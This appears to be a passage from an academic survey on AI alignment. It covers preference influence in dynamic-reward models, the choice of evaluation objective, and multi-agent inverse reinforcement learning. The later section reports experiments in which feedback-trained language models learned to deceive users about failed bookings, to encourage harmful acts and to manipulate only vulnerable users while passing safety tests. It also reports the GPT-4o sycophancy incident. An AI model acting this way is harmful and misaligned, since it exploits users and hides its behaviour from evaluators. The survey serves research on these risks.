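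## Which preferences count when the AI can change them

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the principal's state of mind its own place in the model. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has these parts:

- S, a set of states of the outside world.
- Θ, a set of possible states of mind θ.
- A, the assistant's actions.
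- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next world state and next state of mind, given the present ones and the assistant's action.
- R(s, a; θ), a reward function for each θ. (In the paper it can also depend on the next world state.)

Unlike in an assistance game, the transition rule also returns a new θ, which can depend on the assistant's actions, so the third of the six assumptions no longer holds. Preferences that change on a fixed schedule are the special case in which the new θ doesn't depend on anyone's actions.

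θ now covers anything in the principal's mind that affects how she rates a step, including her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues take her reward function at a given moment to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from the ratings she would give at that moment. If the method can't tell a full stomach from a dislike of breakfast, it will record a change in θ after she eats. They doubt that such cases should count as changes of preference, but they expect learning methods to go on mixing the two up.

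Each θ can rate any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state of mind. For example, someone who has never believed a conspiracy theory can still have a view about what a recommender should show her if she came to believe one.

A state of mind θ is reachable if some policy could bring it about. If one policy is best by the standards of every reachable θ, the assistant can follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which θ's standards apply. They assume that all the reward functions, and the way θ changes, are already known, so better learning would not remove the ambiguity.

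### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, Bob starts in his natural state of mind, and a system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The table shows how he rates each action in each state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
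| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a believer, while Influenced Bob wants always to see it, even if he stops believing. It is therefore unclear which preference the system should follow.

Suppose we let Bob rate each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy content every time earns −100 for the first exposure and 100 for each later one, which makes 100H − 200. With two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. With three, influence wins by 100 to 30, and it stays ahead for every longer horizon. (One table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal at every horizon, but the payoffs and the main text agree on horizons above two.)

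Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising this sum, because they usually treat clicks or other engagement as the reward, and users click according to their preferences at the time.

Carroll and colleagues point to two contested assumptions in the argument that the system should convert Bob because influenced Bob gets 100 from every step. The argument assumes that utility adds up over time and that the two Bobs' numbers are on the same scale. Most of their own eight objectives also rely on adding utility, so the scale is the more serious objection. Choices alone don't reveal the scale, as we saw with β in the Boltzmann model. If influenced Bob's ratings were 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, he would rank every policy the same way, but the total from influencing him would be −100 + 10(H − 1), which is less than 10H for every H.

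If natural Bob objected more strongly when the horizon was longer, influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and there is no obvious point at which the two would stop raising them.

Real-time judgement can favour influencing a person even when she prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. In another of their examples, she rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state of mind, and at 25 and 20 in the influenced one. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, but influencing her until the last step earns 185, because she rates both actions higher once influenced.

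### Why adding θ to the state doesn't settle the matter

We fixed the model of a diner who tires of pasta by putting yesterday's dinner into the state. We could do the same with Bob's state of mind and use a single reward function that depends on both s and θ. The result would be an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

Someone still has to choose the reward for showing conspiracy content to influenced Bob. Setting it to 100 means judging each step by the preferences he has at that step, which is the rule that favours converting him. Setting it to −100 means judging by natural Bob's preferences instead. The larger state allows either number and gives no reason to prefer one. Storing the whole history in the state would let us apply any rule that scores complete histories, but it wouldn't help us choose which rule to use.

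Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that the mathematics may not be enough to determine which preferences should count. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy content.

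Many people would side with energised Diana and with natural Bob. A formula that uses only the payoffs and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. The obvious objection is that the model omits something important, such as whether the system changed the person's mind by misleading her. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but reply that nobody could elicit everything relevant in practice. They also acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly rate a change from one state of mind to another. A model that could do so might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but designers would still have to find out which changes people accept.

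### Derek the poet

If we judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, the system leaves him alone. An assistant that ignores later preferences might seem to have no reason to change them.

Serving a person's initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad for the person who later lives with the result, as shown by a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. He then rates each step at −10, or −500 over fifty steps, but the assistant's score doesn't include these ratings. The assistant's policy would therefore stay the same however miserable the poet became.

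The assistant changes Derek's preferences as a side effect of giving him what he wanted. Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include this. Write π₀ for the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies influence the person. Under this definition, an objective that rewards only random behaviour creates an influence incentive wherever such behaviour happens to change people's minds. In the causal diagrams of the previous section, this influence would not be an instrumental goal.

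Relying on a person's initial preferences can also lock the person into them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he drifts back to his natural state by chance, it will convert him again. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because if Bob is still influenced, he will ask for more of the same content.

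An AI can change a person's preferences without persuasion, by controlling what he gets to do. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whatever job he does. Each soup takes three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. Suppose the player starts out liking only plates. A robot that serves his initial preferences will block him from ever handling an onion, even when handling one would raise the score, because he might come to like it. A robot that counts his enjoyment according to his preferences at each moment will instead block the plates until he gives up and learns to like onions, because there are three times as many onion deliveries to enjoy.

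### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, rₜ(θ) stands for R(sₜ, aₜ; θ), the rating a person in state of mind θ would give to step t. All sums run over H steps and are expected values, and θ_H is the person's state of mind after the last step.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | The case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it |
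| Final | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | People usually judge best in hindsight |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Ignoring later preferences removes the reason to change them |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given π₀) · rₜ(θ) | People should be able to change as they would have without the AI |
| Constrained real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under π₀ | This rules out influence directly |
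| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step only | The assistant gains nothing from future preferences |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ*), for one chosen θ* | One state of mind is the right judge |
| ParetoUD | No sum: the policy must be at least as good as π₀ by every reachable θ, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | Influence is acceptable if every possible self agrees that it helps |

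The next table shows what an optimal assistant does in three cases, assuming Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is longer than two steps. The third case is a website that can show its readers news or clickbait. Clickbait is more rewarding at first but leaves readers disillusioned.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait on the last step |
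| Final | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops on the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
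| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Final reward gives the assistant the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier objections don't count. Maximizing it means converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist even when there is only one step. Converting him scores 100 by the preferences he would have afterward, while leaving him alone scores only 10 by the preferences he would keep.

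Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF for language models resembles this objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence in it has already influenced them. The comparison is loose, because it depends on treating each word as a separate step and assuming that raters start every response in the same state of mind. Carroll and colleagues also class RLHF as myopic if a whole response counts as one step.

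The natural shifts objective doesn't hold people to their current preferences, but it keeps any flaws in how those preferences would have developed without the assistant. Derek would still want to be a poet without the assistant, so the objective still evaluates outcomes by that ambition, and the assistant pushes him to pursue it. Constrained real-time reward protects him by forbidding the assistant to change his preferences at all, even for the better.

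If one θ* is privileged, the result depends on which one is chosen. One candidate, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, is what a person would want if she knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put her in that state of mind and ask her. Even a sensible choice of θ* can change a person's state of mind, as Derek's ambition does.

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every reachable θ

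E[Σ rₜ(θ) | π] ≥ E[Σ rₜ(θ) | π₀]

With Bob, showing any conspiracy content lowers the total by natural Bob's standards, so only inaction passes. The condition does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant could persuade Taylor to become either. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD accepts either career. It never compares one self's numbers with another's, so it avoids the problem of scale that undermines real-time reward.

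### How far ahead the assistant plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon.

The length of the training horizon most directly affects what the assistant can do. If changing somebody's mind takes twenty steps, an assistant trained on ten-step episodes can't discover how to do it. A longer horizon adds new kinds of influence without removing the old ones.

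A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile for the system. Compared with doing nothing, Bob's first exposure lowers reward by 110 and each later one raises it by 90, so the system needs two later steps to come out ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two states of mind, no chance events and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step after influence is higher than the best average available without it, with each self rating its own steps, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person. This is because the initial loss is fixed, while the later advantage grows with every step and eventually exceeds it. The theorem compares averages across two selves, so it is meaningful only to the extent that their rewards can be measured on a common scale.

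The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can take in the later losses that influence causes. As an illustration, suppose a trusting reader rates news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but rates everything at 3 once clickbait has fooled her. A website that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, however, showing only news gives a total of 50, while starting with clickbait gives 8 + 9 × 3 = 35. A website that plans all ten steps does best with nine news stories followed by one clickbait story, for a total of 53. If it instead looks two steps ahead and makes a new plan at every step, it always shows news, because each plan saves clickbait for the second step and is replaced before that step arrives.

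The short horizon is therefore worse here. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons might also allow a recommender to discover how to get users addicted, which takes longer.

Some kinds of influence yield more total reward than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one example, inaction yields a reward of 1 per step, while influence yields −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then one less at each later step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over six, influence totals 10 and inaction 6. Influence stays ahead until the horizon reaches 16 steps, when it totals 15 and inaction 16. A designer who knew about only this kind of influence could avoid it with either a short horizon or a long one. But a real system may have many kinds, each with its own thresholds.

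It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender that always chooses the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session makes one choice at a time and doesn't plan. But if its developers repeatedly deploy it, record how long the sessions last and retrain the predictor on those records, each prediction then includes the effects of the system's own later choices. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is the same procedure as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough and the environment is stable, the procedure converges to the policy that is best over the whole session. Real recommenders meet those conditions only roughly.

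### How much depends on the baseline and the vetoes

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The evidence for the risk of undesirable influence is good, since one bad case is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in general, and few people would want a system that converts Bob or makes Derek miserable. Some other objective could still do better, and they say only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

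The evidence for excessive caution is weaker. Carroll and colleagues judge for themselves how each objective behaves in five examples, and they rate constrained real-time reward acceptable or nearly acceptable in all five. It gets these ratings by following the inaction baseline each time. The examples can't show the harm caution does, because leaving the person alone is never a bad outcome in them. Even leaving Diana on her sofa is rated nearly acceptable. The harm should be clearest for tutors and therapy chatbots, which exist to change people. Carroll and colleagues mention both, but they don't work through a case in which inaction does serious harm.

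Three of the objectives depend on the inaction baseline, as does the definition of influence. A website has to show its readers something, and Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction in their example, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If the site had always shown clickbait, we might just as easily treat showing clickbait as inaction. The constrained objective would then require the site to disillusion its readers, since they would have become disillusioned under inaction.

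The baseline also includes other people's influence on the principal. Suppose that Bob's friends will turn him into a conspiracy theorist next week unless the assistant intervenes. Under natural shifts, the assistant should rate everything after that by a conspiracy theorist's standards, so it should start showing him conspiracy content. Under the constrained objective, it is not allowed to talk him out of his new beliefs, because his preferences must develop exactly as they would have without it. The choice of baseline, which could determine a child's career in the previous section, here determines which changes in a person count as the assistant's doing.

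Another problem with ParetoUD is that it gives a veto to every state of mind that some policy could produce. Suppose the assistant gains one more possible action, which would make the principal hate being helped and rate everything except inaction negatively. Even if the assistant never takes that action, this state of mind is now reachable, so its veto counts. Inaction becomes the only policy that passes, and the assistant may no longer order her groceries. In general, adding a new way to change her mind can only add vetoes, so an assistant that is very good at changing people may be allowed to do very little for them.

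We could withhold the veto from states of mind that only manipulation would produce, but then we would have to decide what counts as manipulation, which is the kind of judgement ParetoUD was meant to make unnecessary. The vetoes also don't depend on how much each self would gain or lose. If one self would lose 1 and every other self would gain 1,000, the policy fails. This follows from refusing to compare selves, and it is easier to accept for a change of career than for a nudge off the sofa.

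Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose preferences are changing, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which preferences count. An assistant might do something similar without maximising any of these eight objectives.

### What trained systems have done

These examples show what optimal policies would do, but training may not find such policies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work had shown that recommender systems can acquire incentives to influence users in harmful ways. One study it cites, from 2022, used simulated users whose preferences shifted with what the system showed them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear whether real recommenders discover harmful multi-step strategies.

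*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that RLHF probably gives language models an incentive to win raters' approval by any available means, and that models may also learn manipulation by imitating text from the internet. To separate these two sources, an experiment needs to compare the same model before and after it trains on feedback, as Williams and colleagues do.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need raters to compare two responses. There were four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in total:

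- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
- Some users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
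- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like chats more realistic: only some users could be won over by harmful answers, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

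A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, and that vulnerable users approve only of encouragement and the others only of sound advice. Encouraging everybody earns an average of −0.96, giving everybody sound advice earns 0.96, and giving each group what it approves of earns 1. The gain over giving everybody sound advice is small, but the reward doesn't penalize treating the groups differently. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

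The usual safeguards worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, the model did better on standard safety tests, but its harmful behaviour hardly decreased. When they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. In the 2% condition, the model showed no difference from the original on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

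Most of this is evidence that training exploits preferences people already have, or their ignorance of what the system did. The therapy model told users what they wanted to hear, and the booking model deceived them. Only the undecided users resemble Bob, because the model changed what they did, which changed how they rated the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, since the simulated users enjoyed the harmful behaviour and gave higher ratings afterwards.

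The experiment also provides little evidence about long horizons. The conversations had one or two steps, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They had no real users either, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about factual and programming questions. Those raters came to hold mistaken beliefs about whether an answer was correct, but their values didn't have to change.

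OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem in a deployed system. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April.

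OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. Relying on users' immediate reactions can't detect a system that pleases people in ways they would reject on reflection. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

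This fits the clickbait case better than Bob's, since the immediate ratings were good and the problems appeared later. OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than an experiment because the company changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also didn't report whether anyone's preferences had changed. Testing that would require asking the same people before and after they used the model, and comparing them with people who hadn't used it.

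## A principal among other people

The fourth of the six assumptions treats everyone except the principal as part of the environment. The assistant may then misread choices she made in response to somebody else, or serve her at other people's expense. If her utility depends on theirs, an assistant that takes everyone into account may also count some people more than others.

Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that ordinary IRL does not distinguish people who make decisions from a passive environment. They think this is reasonable for a stock market with many traders, whose actions partly cancel out, so each trader can treat the rest as random. It is not reasonable when a few large traders dominate the market, because each has to think about what the others will do.

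### Dinner with a friend

Suppose the principal values noodles at 3, pizza at 2 and a friend's company at 2. When the friend is at the pizzeria, going there is worth 4 and going to the noodle bar is worth 3, so under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 she picks the pizzeria 73% of the time. An assistant that doesn't know about the friend will conclude that she values pizza one unit more than noodles, when she actually values it one unit less. It will then order pizza when she eats at home.

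If the friend's plans don't depend on hers, adding his location to the state solves the problem, provided the assistant sometimes sees her choose when he is elsewhere. But the friend may be making a choice too. Suppose he shares her tastes and wants her company. The table gives her utility first and his second.

| | Friend has noodles | Friend has pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Principal has noodles | 5, 5 | 3, 2 |
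| Principal has pizza | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the principal and her friend each expect the other to be at the pizzeria, each does best by going there. They could meet there for years even though both would rather have noodles together. An assistant that treats the friend as part of the environment learns that he is always at the pizzeria and sends her there. If nobody has ever suggested the noodle bar, the assistant can't predict from his past behaviour that he would come, so it needs to know what he wants.

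### Inferring what several people want

Multi-agent IRL models people as players in a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several decision-makers. Each person has a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which may depend on everyone's actions, and the observer tries to infer all of these functions together. Each person's best action depends on what the others do, so the observer needs an assumption about how their choices are related.

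The usual assumption is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own policy. Lin and colleagues also study other possibilities, such as players who cooperate to maximise their total reward, and say that the observer has to know in advance which assumption holds, because the players' actions don't reveal it. In the restaurant example, meeting at the pizzeria is a Nash equilibrium but doesn't maximise the friends' total reward. An observer who assumes that it does will wrongly infer that the friends like having pizza together best.

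Even if the observer picks the right kind of equilibrium, many sets of payoffs fit the same behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with two hunters who can each go after a stag or a hare. In the original game, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If we only see them hunt stag together, we learn that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. These two payoff tables both fit that behaviour.

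| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First hunts hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| First hunts hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In both tables, hunting hare together has become the worst outcome and is no longer an equilibrium. Likewise, seeing the two friends at the pizzeria is no evidence of how much they would enjoy the noodle bar together. *MA-UITD* (2026), which introduces a method for inferring each agent's rewards from recordings, similarly acknowledges that recordings give little evidence about rewards in unrecorded situations, so the estimates there depend largely on the method's built-in assumptions.

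### Noisy players

Many researchers therefore assume a quantal response equilibrium, which extends the Boltzmann model to games. Each person chooses noisily, and knows how noisily the others choose. With two players and a single decision, the first player's policy π₁ satisfies

π₁(a) ∝ exp(β · Σ π₂(b) · R₁(a, b)), with the sum running over the second player's actions b,

and the second player's policy satisfies the matching condition. (*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a variant in which players take turns to make noisy best responses.) Because every action has some probability, the observer occasionally sees what people do in unusual situations.

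Freihaut and Ramponi adopt this model partly because they take the equilibrium to be unique, so the observer needn't work out which one the players have settled on. The equilibrium is unique if people's choices are noisy enough, but not always. In the restaurant game with β = 1, there is only one such equilibrium, and both friends choose noodles 94% of the time. With β = 5, there are three, including one where both almost always choose noodles and one where both choose pizza 99% of the time.

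A unique equilibrium doesn't settle the payoffs either. Take the case with β = 1. Since the friend has noodles 94% of the time, her behaviour gives the observer one equation:

0.94 · (her gain from noodles over pizza when he has noodles) + 0.06 · (her gain when he has pizza) = 2.76

The true gains are 3 and −1, but somebody who didn't care about company and preferred noodles by 2.76 would behave exactly the same way. *DIML* (2026) describes this kind of ambiguity as a central theme of multi-agent IRL. Freihaut and Ramponi trace it to a difference in size between a reward function, which covers every combination of the players' actions, and each player's policy, which covers only that player's own actions.

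Researchers can remove the ambiguity by restricting the payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and assumes that the payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, their equilibrium gives m + n − 2 equations. The weights are unique exactly when d of these equations are independent. A game with ten actions per player has 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the observer can recover at most 18 weights. Such restrictions may suit rival firms, but they don't fit people whose interests align, such as two friends who want to have dinner together.

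### Watching the same person in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, look for more evidence instead. In their model, a person's reward is her "intrinsic" reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in her group. She wants the others to do well if λ is positive and badly if it is negative. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if the observer sees each person in two sufficiently different groups and everyone plays a quantal response equilibrium.

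The restaurant example shows why this helps. Suppose the principal has a second friend, whose company she values just as much and who has noodles half the time. If company matters to her as described, she will now choose noodles 73% of the time. If she cares only about noodles, she will still choose them 94% of the time.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on a simulated kitchen with three slightly hostile chefs, two of whom worked each shift. They gave the method 1,000 recordings, either all of one pair or spread across the three pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating the chefs' intrinsic rewards was 0.225 with one pair and 0.016 with three. The result depends somewhat on the technique, since another of their methods did nearly as well with a single group in some randomly generated games.

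However, the chefs were simulations built to follow the model. The model also assumes that people know what the others want, and that a person cares equally about everyone she deals with. The second assumption seems wrong for friendship, because many people would cross town to eat with one friend but not with another.

Norms can also mislead an assistant about what its principal wants, since a principal who wears a tie to work may hate ties. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people understand a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in the same setting, and separate its influence from each person's desires. Their model predicted well how people inferred norms in two scenarios. An assistant could reason in the same way. If everyone in the office wears a tie, the principal's tie is little evidence of her taste.

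### Serving her at other people's expense

Suppose the assistant has understood the principal perfectly. A clinic releases one appointment, and the assistant can book it the instant it appears. Having the appointment is worth 3 to her, while her neighbour, who needs it more, loses 10. If she puts a weight of c on his losses, the assistant scores the booking at

3 − 10c

and makes it whenever c is below 0.3. Taken together, the two of them lose 7 (assuming that their utilities are on one scale). If she is indifferent to him, the assistant would make the booking however much he lost.

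In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who helped to introduce the assistance game, argues against this sort of loyalty by imagining a robot, Robbie, that considers only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie might steal for her, and making her liable would only teach it to avoid detection. Even within the law, it would find countless ways to benefit her at other people's expense. Russell thinks that people mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't ingenious enough to find them. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the argument at length in his review on Overcoming Bias, *Russell's Human Compatible*.

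If Harriet has a good record because she lacks ingenuity, that record is no evidence that she cares about her neighbours. Separating norms from desires can make the problem worse. An assistant that correctly learns that she queues only out of custom, and then maximises only her desires, has no reason to queue on her behalf.

Russell also rejects the opposite extreme, a robot that gives everyone equal weight, because nobody would buy it. He suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid. Hanson objects, correctly, that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her, but the weight limits the damage. If Harriet counts k times as much as anyone else, Robbie will take an action that benefits her by g and harms others by ℓ whenever ℓ is less than kg. With k = 2, Robbie leaves the clinic appointment alone, because the loss of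 10 to others is more than 2 × 3 = 6, but would take it if it were worth 6 to Harriet.

Hanson also replies that most people would have such robots, which would work together to watch for violations and discourage them, so the problem would be no worse than with clever human servants. That seems plausible for theft, but the reply is weaker for people who have no robot and for behaviour that breaks no rule.

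Designers could also add constraints to a loyal assistant, and each kind has its own gap:

- Law. If the assistant treats a fine as a cost, a fine of 20 with a 10% chance of being caught costs only 2 on average, so it will break the law for a gain of 3. A flat prohibition avoids this calculation, but booking an appointment very quickly is legal.
- Norms. An assistant could follow the norms it infers, including those that its principal would happily drop. But norms developed among people with limited time and attention, and there may be none against checking a clinic's website every second.
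- Side-effect penalties. The designer subtracts an amount for each change that the assistant makes, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But changing the name on an appointment is a tiny change by most physical measures, and saving a neighbour's house from fire is a large one.

A penalty that tracked harm more closely would have to measure the neighbour's losses, so the assistant would have to learn his preferences too. A reader commenting on Hanson's review suggests a version of this in which the assistant measures harm and help to others from the status quo and gives harm more weight. Somebody then has to define the status quo, and we saw with the inaction baseline how much can depend on that definition.

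### When utilities depend on each other

Once the assistant considers two people's utilities, it has to deal with the possibility that each depends on the other. Write w₁ and w₂ for the two people's own well-being, leaving aside their feelings about each other. Let c₁₂ be how much the first person cares about the second person's utility, and c₂₁ the reverse:

u₁ = w₁ + c₁₂u₂
u₂ = w₂ + c₂₁u₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = w₁ + c₁₂w₂ + c₁₂c₂₁u₁, so

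u₁ = (w₁ + c₁₂w₂) / (1 − c₁₂c₂₁)
u₂ = (w₂ + c₂₁w₁) / (1 − c₁₂c₂₁)

If both people have a well-being of 10 and both coefficients are 0.5, each has a utility of 15/0.75 = 20. Each person's happiness makes the other happier, which in turn makes the first happier, so each person's utility is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20.

The equations have a unique solution unless c₁₂c₂₁ = 1. If both coefficients are 1, there is no solution unless w₁ + w₂ = 0, which is usually not the case. If the product is above 1, a solution exists but makes little sense. With coefficients of 2 and 1, for example, u₁ = −(w₁ + 2w₂), so two people who love each other would both be worse off whenever either did better.

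Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, therefore assume that the product of the two coefficients is below 1, a condition they call "non-explosive mutual affection". This also limits mutual spite, because two negative coefficients have a positive product. The paper adds a stricter condition, that the product is also above −1. Otherwise, if the two people start with slightly wrong ideas of each other's utility and keep revising their own in response, the revisions don't settle down. With coefficients of 2 and −1, the product is −2, so the equations have a sensible solution but any small error grows.

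Now suppose that the first person cares about the second and the second is indifferent, so c₁₂ = 0.5 and c₂₁ = 0. Then u₁ = w₁ + 0.5w₂ and u₂ = w₂, and their sum is

u₁ + u₂ = w₁ + 1.5w₂

An assistant that maximises this sum gives the second person's well-being one and a half times the weight of the first person's. If it has one gift to give, worth 12 to the first person or 10 to the second, it chooses the second person, because the 10 is weighted up to 15. In general, each person's weight is proportional to one plus the other's feelings for them, so the assistant favours popular people over those whom nobody cares about.

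This double counting arises when a designer, worried about robots loyal to one person, adds the friend's utility to a score that already includes the principal's concern for him. It doesn't arise when the assistant serves only the principal's utility. If she values a unit for her friend half as much as a unit for herself, w₁ + 0.5w₂ counts her concern for him once.

Having people care about each other's well-being rather than each other's utility, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, would still leave the sum giving extra weight to people whom others care about. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) uses a form similar to the well-being one and notes that the utility form can be converted into it. With two people, dividing by 1 − c₁₂c₂₁ doesn't change which option someone prefers, so the first person acts as if she put a weight of c₁₂ on the second person's well-being.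 With more people, concern spreads. If she cares about her friend's utility and he cares about his sister's, she has a reason to help the sister.

### Envy and status goods

Envy corresponds to a negative coefficient. If c₁₂ = −0.5 and c₂₁ = 0, the sum is w₁ + 0.5w₂, so the second person counts for half as much because the first person envies him. If c₁₂ = −1.5, the sum is w₁ − 0.5w₂, and the assistant would harm him even if the first person gained nothing for herself.

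Status goods, which people value partly because others lack them, have a similar effect. Suppose paying for an expensive watch lowers the well-being of either of two neighbours by 2 units, and being the only one with a watch is worth 3 to its owner and −3 to the other. If each has a loyal assistant that takes the other neighbour's behaviour as given, both assistants will buy a watch. Buying leaves an assistant's principal with 1 rather than 0 if the other neighbour has no watch, and −2 rather than −3 if he has one. Both neighbours end up 2 units worse off than if neither had a watch.

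### Whether these preferences should count

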